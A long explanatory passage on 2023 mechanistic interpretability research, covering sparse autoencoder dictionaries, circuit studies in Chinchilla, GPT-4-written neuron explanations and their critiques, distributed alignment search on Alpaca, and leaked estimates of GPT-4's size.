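If the dictionary has 4,096 features, *f* is a list of 4,096 numbers, none of them negative. The decoder then uses this list to rebuild the original 512 activations:

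*x̂* = *W_d f* + *b_d*

Each column of *W_d* is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the activation of its feature, plus a constant offset *b_d*. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to minimise:

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λ* × (sum of the entries of *f*)

The squared error is the reconstruction loss. The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by *λ*, a coefficient that the researchers choose. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from a few active features rather than from thousands of slightly active ones, which would explain nothing. The columns of *W_d* all have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns.

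Recovering 4,096 feature values from 512 numbers is impossible in general, because infinitely many combinations of features would give the same 512 numbers. But if nearly all of the 4,096 are zero, it is often possible to work out which ones are not. Mathematicians have stronger algorithms for this than an autoencoder, but Bricken and colleagues worried that those algorithms might find features that the transformer itself could not use. An autoencoder has much the same structure as an MLP layer, so the features it can recover should be closer to those the model can use.

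Some features stop activating during training, so at four points the team reset these "dead" features to match inputs the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They trained dictionaries of many sizes, from 512 features (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron). Most of their analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features. In a sample of 100 million tokens, 168 of these features never activated and another 292 activated less than once per million tokens, so the team set these aside.

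"Towards Monosemanticity" found no single measure of a dictionary's quality. It relied on inspecting the features by hand, checking how often each one fired, measuring the reconstruction error, and testing the method on toy data with a known right answer.

### The Arabic script feature

The team examined a few features in much more detail than the rest, including one that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature was active. This share rose with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5.

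The Arabic feature did not fire on all Arabic text. It missed several examples of "al-", the Arabic for "the", but another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Over 40 million tokens, the first feature's activity correlated at 0.74 with a simple score for how likely a token was to be Arabic.

The autoencoder is trained only on neuron activations, without information about how the rest of the transformer uses them, so the feature's effect on the output is a fairly independent check. When Bricken and colleagues subtracted the feature from the layer's activations, the transformer got worse at predicting Arabic tokens. The tokens whose logits the feature raised most were also Arabic characters or pieces of them.

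Nobody would have found this feature by looking at neurons one at a time. Its direction gives noticeable weight to 27 neurons, and the one that tracked the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part. The team pointed out that languages are good candidates for sharing neurons because a passage is seldom in two languages at once.

To check that the feature was not an accident of one training run, the team trained a second transformer on the same data from a different random seed and built a dictionary for that too. They then looked for the closest match to each feature they had studied:

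| Feature | Correlation with a simple test for that kind of text | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 (binary data written as text) | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The low figure for base64 is probably due more to the test than to the feature, because the test also counted hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature.

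Features can also interact through the text the model writes. In the smallest dictionary, one feature fires on words in capitals and makes an underscore likely to come next, while another fires on underscores and makes a word in capitals likely. Together they can produce variable names such as "ARRAY_MAX_VALUE". This explains a small piece of behaviour, though the features are connected through the model's output, not through a circuit inside it.

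### Testing the other features

The team had picked those four features because simple rules can identify the text they respond to. A feature for fantasy games would be much harder to check. To find out whether typical features were also interpretable, one of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He judged 412 sets of examples from the whole range of activations, because top activations alone can make a polysemantic neuron look as if it has one meaning. On a scale from 0 to 14, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant that he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Weak activations fitted the hypotheses less well than strong ones.

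One person's scores on 162 items are limited evidence, so Bricken and colleagues also automated the test. They showed Claude, Anthropic's language model, text where a feature or neuron was active, asked it to write an explanation, and had it use the explanation to predict activations on new text. Claude's predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens a feature or neuron would promote, and was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

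More broadly, a typical feature in one transformer had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other, compared with 0.46 for a typical neuron. But the two models had the same architecture and training data, so this shows only that similar features appear when the random seed changes.

The features might also have reflected the text rather than the model, since some patterns in English will be visible in the activations of any network that processes it. To test this, the team shuffled the numbers within each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed the structure learned in training, and built a dictionary for the shuffled model. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the team could make little sense of most of the others. Human scoring favoured the trained model's features, but the automated scoring of activations gave the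 shuffled model a higher median, because a feature that always fires on the same word is easy to explain and predict.

This problem also appeared in other models. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained and randomised versions of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, across a wide range of sizes. In many settings, the dictionaries of the two versions scored similarly on both automated explanations and reconstruction. High scores on these measures are therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has found anything the model learned. A feature's effects on the output are better evidence, because Claude's guesses about which tokens a feature promotes were no better than chance when the weights were shuffled.

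### How much of the layer the features explain

Even if every feature were readable, together they might account for only a small part of what the MLP layer does. The team measured this by replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and seeing how much worse the transformer became at predicting text. They compared the damage with what happened when they set the activations to zero:

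share recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstruction − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79%. The largest, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5%.

Bricken and colleagues warned readers not to take these percentages at face value. They expected a long tail of rare features, so each additional percentage point would need more features than the last. They also doubted that all the features were interpretable or had only one meaning. Under this measurement, a dictionary gets the same credit for a feature that nobody can interpret, or that has several meanings, as for the Arabic one.

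The comparison with zero is also generous, because a model without its MLP layer may do especially badly, which makes any replacement look good. According to an appendix to the work, the percentage is an overestimate for this reason. Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, measured the effect in a similar model. Replacing every activation with its average, which carries no information about the text, recovered 25%. Nanda's own dictionary recovered 92% measured from zero and about 89% measured from the average, so the choice of baseline made only a small difference.

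A more serious problem, from the same appendix, is that the team could reach similarly high percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP layer. Much of the layer's benefit must therefore come from things even a small layer can learn, and the missing few percent could contain a large share of the rarer and more complicated computation.

A stricter test would replace the real feature activations with activations that a language model predicted from the written explanations alone. The percentage would then measure how much of the layer people could explain in words. The team did not run this test. They estimated that a straightforward version, covering 100,000 features on a single 4,096-token passage, would cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

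### Feature splitting

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and their choice changes what they find. The 512-feature dictionary had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three base64 features, and the 16,384-feature dictionary had many more. The team called this "feature splitting."

The three base64 features in the middle dictionary were puzzling at first. One fired mainly on letters and another on digits. Both promoted nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit feature promoted digits much less. This is because the model's tokenizer normally combines two digits in a row into one token, so another digit is unlikely to follow a single-digit token. The third feature fired on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. Nobody had thought to look for this distinction, and a method that searches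 only for expected concepts would have missed it.

Splitting can produce many features for the same word. One of the larger dictionaries has more than a hundred that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts. The feature for "the" in mathematical writing makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next, while a narrower one for machine learning writing does the same for "dataset" and "classifier".

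It is unclear whether the model itself has a hundred features for "the" or combines one feature for "the" with another for the subject matter. The L1 penalty favours one specific feature over two general ones, so the splitting could be partly an artefact. But Bricken and colleagues thought it was at least partly real. If the model only added the effects of "the" and "physics", it would promote everything that follows "the" and everything that occurs in physics. A dedicated feature can promote just the nouns that follow "the" in physics.

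Features in the toy models repelled one another and spread out fairly evenly, but features in the transformer formed tight clusters, apparently because related features have similar effects on the output. Some features might be continuous families rather than single directions. In that case, the model may have no definite number of features, and a small dictionary is better thought of as a summary than as an incomplete list.

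It also makes it hard to know when a list of features is complete. The team kept finding rarer features with larger dictionaries, which suggested that even a dictionary of 131,072 features had missed some of those in a layer of 512 neurons. This matters for safety because Elhage and colleagues had hoped that researchers might one day list all of a model's features and use the list to argue that certain harmful behaviours could not occur.

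### A replication and some deeper models

Nanda repeated the experiment on another one-layer model, with 2,048 neurons and a slightly different activation function. Training the dictionary of 16,384 features on 2 billion tokens took about 12 hours on a single graphics card. Six of the first eight reasonably common features Nanda examined seemed interpretable. One responded to phrases such as "and I" and promoted "'ll" as the next token. About 92% of the common features were spread over many neurons, which supports the claim that features rarely correspond to single neurons.

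However, about 60% of the features in Nanda's dictionary fired on fewer than one token in 10,000 and had no apparent meaning. Nearly all of them responded to the same direction in the activations. A second autoencoder, started from a different seed, also found that direction, but Nanda couldn't work out what it meant. These features contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. Anthropic's main dictionary had far fewer of them, perhaps because Nanda used a simpler method to reset unused features.

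Bricken and colleagues hoped to apply the method to frontier models despite the likely cost, and researchers did later build dictionaries for versions of Claude and GPT-4. In October 2023, though, the main evidence that it worked on models with more than one layer came from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), published the month before. That paper studied two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and mostly decomposed the residual stream instead of the MLP neurons. Its autoencoder was also simpler, with a decoder matrix that was the transpose of the encoder matrix.

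They had GPT-4 write explanations of the features and GPT-3.5 use these to predict activations. On average, the features scored higher than individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by two standard statistical methods, PCA and independent component analysis. The advantage was large in the early layers of the smaller model but shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that later features might be more complex, or might be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 did not see. The early-layer scores also call for some caution, given the results with shuffled weights, because features that respond to single words are the easiest to explain.

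Cunningham and colleagues ran a stronger test on the indirect object task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. They used activation patching at one layer of the larger Pythia model, replacing the activations of individual features with those from copies of the sentences in which a different name was the right answer. To bring the model's output equally close to its output for the copy, they had to replace fewer dictionary features than PCA directions, and the replacements changed the residual stream less. The features had therefore isolated the information about the name more precisely, even though the autoencoder had not been trained for this task.

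They also traced features from one layer to the next. In the smaller model, they picked a last-layer feature that promotes closing brackets, removed earlier features one at a time, and noted which removals weakened it. Repeating this layer by layer gave a diagram of the features that feed into the bracket feature. The diagram was made up of features with readable descriptions, whereas the circuits in GPT-2 small were made up of whole attention heads.

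But the dictionaries lost a lot of information. When the team replaced the activations of one layer in the smaller model with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between) rose from 25 to 40. That is a large drop in quality from altering just one layer. The method also worked poorly on MLP layers, the part of the network that Bricken and colleagues had decomposed in their one-layer model. Outside the early layers, so many features were dead that a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons could have fewer working features than the layer had neurons.

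## What happened in 2023 when researchers tried larger models

The larger of the two Pythia models that Cunningham and colleagues studied had 410 million parameters. Earlier in 2023, three other teams had tried to explain models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. A team at Google DeepMind looked for a circuit, much as Wang and colleagues had done in GPT-2 small. OpenAI had GPT-4 describe every neuron in a model. A group based mainly at Stanford guessed the algorithm a model might be using and searched the model's activations for signs of that algorithm.

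### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters. It has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads in total, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. The researchers wanted to know whether the usual interpretability methods would still work at that size. They also wanted to learn what information the model's components pass to each other, since most earlier circuit studies had focused more on how it flows between them.

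They chose multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that ranges from high school biology to professional accounting. Each prompt gave a question and four answers labelled (A) to (D), and ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token should be a letter. Besides working out which answer is right, the model has to find the letter that goes with it. Smaller models in the Chinchilla family could not do this:

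| Parameters | Accuracy scored by letter | Accuracy scored by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would score 25%, and the 7-billion-parameter model did a little better than that when the team scored it on the text of the answers, so it had some of the knowledge but could not turn it into a letter. The team confirmed this with questions that required no knowledge, only picking which of four options matched a given token. Only the largest model beat chance. Matching answers to letters was a simple, rule-like task like those researchers had already studied with circuit methods, but they could not have studied it in the smaller models. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that it takes a large model only because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text.

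They first measured the direct effect of each head and MLP layer, meaning how much it added to the logit of the correct letter compared with the average for the four letters. They averaged this over 128 questions from six topics that Chinchilla is good at. They found that 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, less than 1% of the model's heads and MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. As a check, they ran Chinchilla on one question but replaced the outputs of all 45 components with their outputs from another question. The model then gave the second question's letter most of the time.

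Patching components one at a time gave less clear results. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the team had no satisfying explanation for the difference.

The most interesting of the 32 heads are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and raise that letter's logit. Other heads attend to all four labels about equally, or mostly to one letter whatever the question. A head that always attends to "B" can't solve the task by itself, so Chinchilla's good score comes partly from components that don't individually follow any general method. Most of the MLP layers also help strongly with only one or two letters.

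Attention only reaches backwards, and each label comes before its answer, so the position of "B" cannot contain information about the text of answer B. The correct letter heads must therefore get this information from elsewhere. Lieberum and colleagues found preliminary evidence for a group of "content gatherer" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the text of the correct answer and move information about it to the end. The correct letter heads then use this information to select the matching label. The team did not verify every step of this account.

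### What the correct letter heads respond to

An attention head derives a vector called a query from the current position and compares it with other vectors called keys. Lieberum and colleagues collected the queries and keys of the correct letter heads on 1,024 questions, subtracted the averages, and looked for the few directions along which these vectors varied most. When the team restricted the heads to three of these directions, the heads did as well on the MMLU questions as before. In one typical head, the keys for the four labels sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the corner for the correct label.

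Four points measured from their average never need more than three dimensions, so the number three is less surprising than it sounds. But the result showed that the heads used little besides those dimensions to tell the labels apart, and it gave the team something small enough to interpret.

The team guessed that the three dimensions encode "first item in the list", "second item" and so on. If they encoded only position, changing the labels should not matter. But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only between a third and a half of the loss. Changing the punctuation or removing the opening line of the prompt made no real difference. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the correct letter heads did not seem to contribute.

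The heads therefore seem to combine a general feature for position in a list with something specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote short pseudocode for the heads, but warned that its variable names were only roughly right. Nobody could use it to predict how a head would behave on a list labelled 1, 2, C and D. That is a serious limit for safety work, where the most worrying inputs may be ones nobody has tested.

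The study deliberately left out how Chinchilla knows which answer is correct, which is most of what makes MMLU hard for people. Because its measure compared the four letters with one another, it also left out how the model knows that a letter should come next. Wang and colleagues' circuit had the same kind of gap. Nanda, who co-wrote the Chinchilla study, said that nothing had fundamentally broken at scale, but described finding the circuit as a "many month manual slog".

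### GPT-4's explanations of 307,200 neurons

OpenAI had already tried to take people out of the process. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure, which has three steps:

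1. **Explain.** Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text. Show GPT-4 the 20 on which the neuron was most active, with the activation at each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** Give GPT-4 the description without the real activations, and have it predict how active the neuron will be at each token of some text.
3. **Score.** Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means the description predicted the pattern perfectly.

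Bricken and colleagues later used much the same procedure, with Claude in place of GPT-4, to check the features in their dictionary.

The correlation is a substitute for a stricter test, in which the experimenter replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL is running and measures how much the model's output changes. Bills and colleagues considered this test better but found that it took too much compute to use widely. They checked that the two kinds of score roughly agreed and that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

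OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Scores were lower for neurons in later layers and fell steeply when OpenAI applied the method to larger models, which is a problem for using it on frontier models. OpenAI suggested that the later layers of larger models might be harder to explain. More capable explainer models produced better explanations, but the improvement was slow, and GPT-4's explanations were still worse than those written by people.

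Part of the trouble may have been trying to explain individual neurons. Bills and colleagues also tried explaining directions that combine several neurons. Starting from a random direction in one layer, they alternated between having GPT-4 explain it and adjusting it to fit the explanation better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in that layer. This fits the idea that superposition spreads features over many neurons, but the procedure had adjusted the directions to do well on the same kind of score used to judge them.

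Even a perfect score would leave a lot unexplained, because the descriptions cover only the text that makes a neuron fire. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that fires on full stops might make a capital letter more likely to come next or help to count sentences, and its description would be the same in both cases.

### Testing the most confident explanations

Four months later, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of these explanations. They counted about 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and randomly sampled 300 of them.

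They first checked whether each neuron fired on text that matched its explanation. For an explanation such as "color-related words", they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text there matched the explanation.

On average, the neurons fired on only 64% of the examples that fitted their explanations, and the explanations covered only half of the places where the neurons fired. A neuron that supposedly responded to four-digit years fired on "1959" but not on "2003". The neuron for colours fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". Another, described as responding to days of the week, did not fire on a "Thursday" but fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The explanations were far better than random ones,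 which predicted essentially nothing. But within this top group, a higher score from GPT-4 did not mean a more accurate explanation.

Huang and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how a bad explanation can score well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as firing on "2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about one of the two years, but the scoring used only ten passages per neuron, five where the neuron was most active and five chosen at random. "2001" is unlikely to appear in any of them, so the mistake would probably not affect the score.

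Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test. They chose tasks that GPT-2 XL could do and that depended on a particular concept, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". They replaced the activations of selected neurons with activations from a prompt about a different country. If those neurons carry the location, the model should name the other country's capital. Since many neurons had similar explanations, they ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4 judged the concept to explain them, and replaced larger and larger groups from the top of the ranking.

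On most tasks, changing neurons chosen this way had about as much effect as changing neurons chosen at random. The one exception was numbers, where the method did better than random selection but much worse than choosing the neurons whose activity best tracked the concept. With that simpler method, a fifth of the neurons in the first layer could account for 80% of the causal effect, but that was still hundreds of neurons. The team found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way.

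Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron may still matter in some task that nobody tried. But the neurons they tested were the ones with the most confident explanations, so the results give little reason to trust the explanations of the other 99%. The researchers also doubted that ordinary English was precise enough to describe what neurons do. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves unclear whether pasta counts.

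### Looking for an algorithm in Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA that other researchers had trained to follow instructions. They wrote down algorithms that would solve a task and tested which best matched the model's internal behaviour, rather than examining components to find out what each one does.

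Each prompt gave Alpaca a price and two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and told it to answer yes if the price fell between them and no otherwise. Alpaca got 85% of these prompts right when the gap between the limits was neither very small nor very large. Wu and colleagues proposed four algorithms that all give the correct answer every time, so they can be told apart only by the intermediate values they calculate. One of them checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, then answers yes if both are true.

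To test an algorithm, they swapped an intermediate value between two prompts. For example:

- Prompt 1 has limits of $2 and $8 and a price of $9. The price is above the lower limit but not below the upper one, so the answer is no.
- Prompt 2 has limits of $3 and $7 and a price of $5. The price is within both limits, so the answer is yes.

If the algorithm used the "below the upper limit" value from prompt 2 when answering prompt 1, its answer would change to yes. The experimenter then makes the equivalent swap in Alpaca by patching the part of the activations that is supposed to hold that value. If Alpaca's answer also changes to yes, the two match. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which they match.

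The difficulty is finding the right part of the activations. At each position, the output of an Alpaca layer is a vector of 4,096 numbers, and the value could be spread across all of them. Wu and colleagues used a method called Boundless DAS (distributed alignment search), which learns a rotation of this 4,096-dimensional space. After the rotation, the value should occupy a small block of dimensions that the experimenter can swap without touching the rest. Training adjusts the rotation and the size of the block to make the model's answers after each swap agree with the algorithm's. They repeated the search at different positions in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers. These were the best results for each algorithm:

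| Intermediate values in the algorithm | Best match with Alpaca | Match with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Is it above the lower limit, and is it below the upper one? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two limits as a single range | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca makes mistakes on 15% of prompts, so the highest score to expect is about 0.85. Wu and colleagues concluded that the model checks the price against the limits rather than working from the midpoint or treating the range as a single value. In successful runs, each value took up only 5–10% of the dimensions.

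A search with 16.8 million adjustable numbers might find a match in almost anything, so the team ran the same method on a LLaMA model with random parameters, which could not do the task. The best match was 0.69, about the score from always predicting the most common answer. They could also find directions that made the random model output "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". But the matches in the random model fell to zero when the team changed the prompts, while those in Alpaca held up. In Alpaca, a rotation learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 worked equally well with $2.51 and $5.51. Adding irrelevant text to the start of the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False", lowered the score only slightly.

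The study therefore gave good causal evidence, from a model much larger than GPT-2 small, that certain activations play the role of a price check. It did not explain how Alpaca's heads and neurons carry out the comparison. The method can only test algorithms that somebody has already thought of, and it may miss values that the model stores in a form more complicated than a block of dimensions.

### Can the method find things that aren't there?

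In November 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this kind of search can produce an illusion. Swapping part of the activations may change the model's answer in the expected way even though the model doesn't normally use that part.

They demonstrate the problem with a network of three hidden units that simply copies its input. For an input *x*, the units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is:

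0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = *x*

Only unit 3 does any work. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Now run the network on the input 1, and patch in activations from the input 5 along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes:

0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

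The network now behaves as if its input had been 5, but unit 3 still has its old value. The patch used the variation in unit 1 to switch on unit 2, creating a route to the output that the network never uses on its own. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that units 1 and 2 carry the signal.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used the original version of DAS to look for a direction that encodes which name came first, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared when they patched it. A reduction of more than 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average. They then removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, and patched again:

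| Where they searched | Whole direction | After removing the part with no effect | All activations there |
|---|---|---|---|
| One MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP layer contributes little to the task, and patching the whole layer did not reduce the preference. Patching one direction within it had a large effect, but most of that effect depended on the part of the direction that is normally irrelevant. Removing that part hardly changed the result for the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to exist in most MLP layers that sit between two communicating components, and they found them even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They advise searching in the residual stream and checking the result in other ways.

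Wu and several of the same colleagues replied in January 2024 with *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and consider these directions real facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that Makelov and colleagues' test would rule out good explanations. Everyone agrees that unit 3 is the right answer in the three-unit network, but after removing the part of its direction that has no effect on the output, the same patch from 1 to 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

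This calculation shortens the remaining direction. Rescaling it to its original length makes the output 5 again, but the output is then also 5 for the misleading direction. With or without this rescaling, the test cannot distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in such a small network. It did distinguish them in GPT-2 small, so the example is a weaker objection to the results there.

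The reply's stronger point is that the patch in GPT-2 small changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with about 85% in Alpaca. Wu and colleagues regard the GPT-2 small result as a failure to find anything. A measure based on logits can show a large effect even when the answer stays the same. For example, if a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name falls by about half, but the model still picks it. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that the shift is large for one component, since three such components together would be enough to change the answer.

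The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, close to the original figures. Makelov and colleagues did not run their tests on Alpaca. The price-check result is better supported than the MLP direction, because the search used the outputs of whole layers and its findings carried over to new prompts, but all of those prompts were versions of the same question about a price range.

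All three teams got their tools to run on models with billions of parameters. Two of the studies had good causal evidence, but each covered only a small part of what its model does. One covered how the model chooses the letter for an answer it has already worked out, and the other covered how the model checks a price against two limits. OpenAI covered every neuron in GPT-2 XL, but its one-line descriptions were mostly poor, and even those GPT-4 rated highly were often wrong.

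## How far the explained systems stood from GPT-4

Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, was the largest model in these 2023 studies. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so it is hard to work out how much larger it was.

### What is known about GPT-4's size

OpenAI left GPT-4's size out of its technical report, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. The OpenAI researchers who spoke to Fortune (2023) at the launch also did not disclose the size, the training data or the number of chips. All public figures for GPT-4's scale are therefore leaked or inferred.

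Early figures for GPT-4's size varied widely. Ten days after the release, Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) put it at 1 trillion parameters. The reporter interviewed eight people familiar with the company's history, but the sentence giving the model's size names no source. Others inferred the size from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) first arrived at about 17 trillion parameters this way. A model that large would have needed some 28 trillion tokens of training text, about 60 times what was available for GPT-3, so the paper settled on a different design with about 1.1 trillion parameters. Another calculation, based on an estimate of GPT-4's training compute, put the size that would make the best use of that compute at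 about 400 billion parameters, with a range from 100 billion to 1 trillion.

The figure most people now use for GPT-4's size comes from leaks. In June 2023, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each, for a total of 1.76 trillion. In July, Patel and Wong (2023) sold subscribers a detailed account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, which they said drew on many sources. Copies soon appeared online. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), the account gave GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, with 16 "experts" of about 111 billion parameters each. The two leaks agree on the total but not on the number of experts, so at least one is wrong about the design.

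In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a small router selects which of them process each token. According to the July leak, GPT-4 used two of its 16 experts for each token. The newsletter *The LLM Parameter Lie* (2026) puts the number of parameters used per token at roughly 280 billion, which is at least arithmetically consistent. Two experts have 222 billion parameters, which leaves about 58 billion for parts that every token uses, such as the attention heads. Those 58 billion plus all 16 experts total 1.83 trillion.

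Patel and Wong also gave an argument for this design that doesn't depend on a leak. An ordinary "dense" model has to load every parameter from memory for each token it writes. They calculated that even a server with eight of Nvidia's newest chips could not run a trillion-parameter dense model at 33 tokens per second, roughly the speed of a very fast reader. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips, so if GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters, it can't have used all of them on every token. The calculation is not evidence that GPT-4 was that large.

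Later sources mostly repeat the leaks. Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024), written for the research group Epoch AI, gives 1.8 trillion parameters without deriving the figure. Epoch AI's database guide, *Estimation*, uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" training compute estimate because it relies on secondhand reporting. Such an estimate could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction. The public evidence for GPT-4's size is of the same kind. Nvidia's chief executive later showed a slide with a 1.8-trillion-parameter "GPT-MoE". Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* describes how many people took this to be GPT-4, though OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied the earlier leak. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) still treats the number as an outside estimate.

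The 1.8 trillion figure is credible but unconfirmed. The 280 billion figure is less certain because it depends on the leaked design as well as the leaked total.

### The systems side by side

| System | Parameters | Layers | What researchers explained by the end of 2023 | How completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | about 200,000, without token tables | 1 | Features in its MLP layer | 4,096 features recovered 79% of the layer's benefit, though not all were readable |
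| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 12 | Choosing a name in one kind of sentence, and choosing a later year | 87% and just under 90% of the model's score, with worse results on stricter tests |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | What text each MLP neuron responds to | Under 1% of descriptions scored at least 0.8, and many of those were wrong |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 80 | Choosing the letter for an answer it has already worked out | 45 components gave 80% of the direct positive effect, with some steps unverified |
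| GPT-4 | about 1.8 trillion (leaked) | 120 (leaked) | No published mechanistic explanation | None |

OpenAI originally listed GPT-2 small at 117 million parameters, but a full count gives about 124 million. The parameter count for the one-layer transformer is calculated from the widths that Bricken and colleagues report (512 neurons and a residual stream of 128 numbers) and assumes attention heads of the usual size.

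The ratios below are GPT-4's leaked figures divided by each system's. The four smaller models are dense, so they use all their parameters on every token.

| GPT-4 compared with | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 9,000,000 times | 1,400,000 times | 120 times |
| GPT-2 small | 15,000 times | 2,400 times | 10 times |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 times | 190 times | 2.5 times |
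| Chinchilla | 26 times | 4 times | 1.5 times |

The gap can therefore look hopeless or small, depending on which model is compared with GPT-4. According to the same leaked figure, GPT-4 was 15,000 times the size of the best-explained language model and four times the size of another model that researchers had already worked on.

The ratio of GPT-4's size to the one-layer transformer's depends on which parameters are counted. The transformer's count of 200,000 excludes the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. If its vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, those tables would add 12.8 million parameters, and the ratio would drop from nine million to about 140,000.

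### Total size or size per token

The per-token figure is the better estimate of the work involved in tracing how the model answered one prompt, because only the parameters that took part matter. To show that a model never does a certain thing, a researcher has to consider every expert, because an unusual prompt might activate one that none of the test prompts did.

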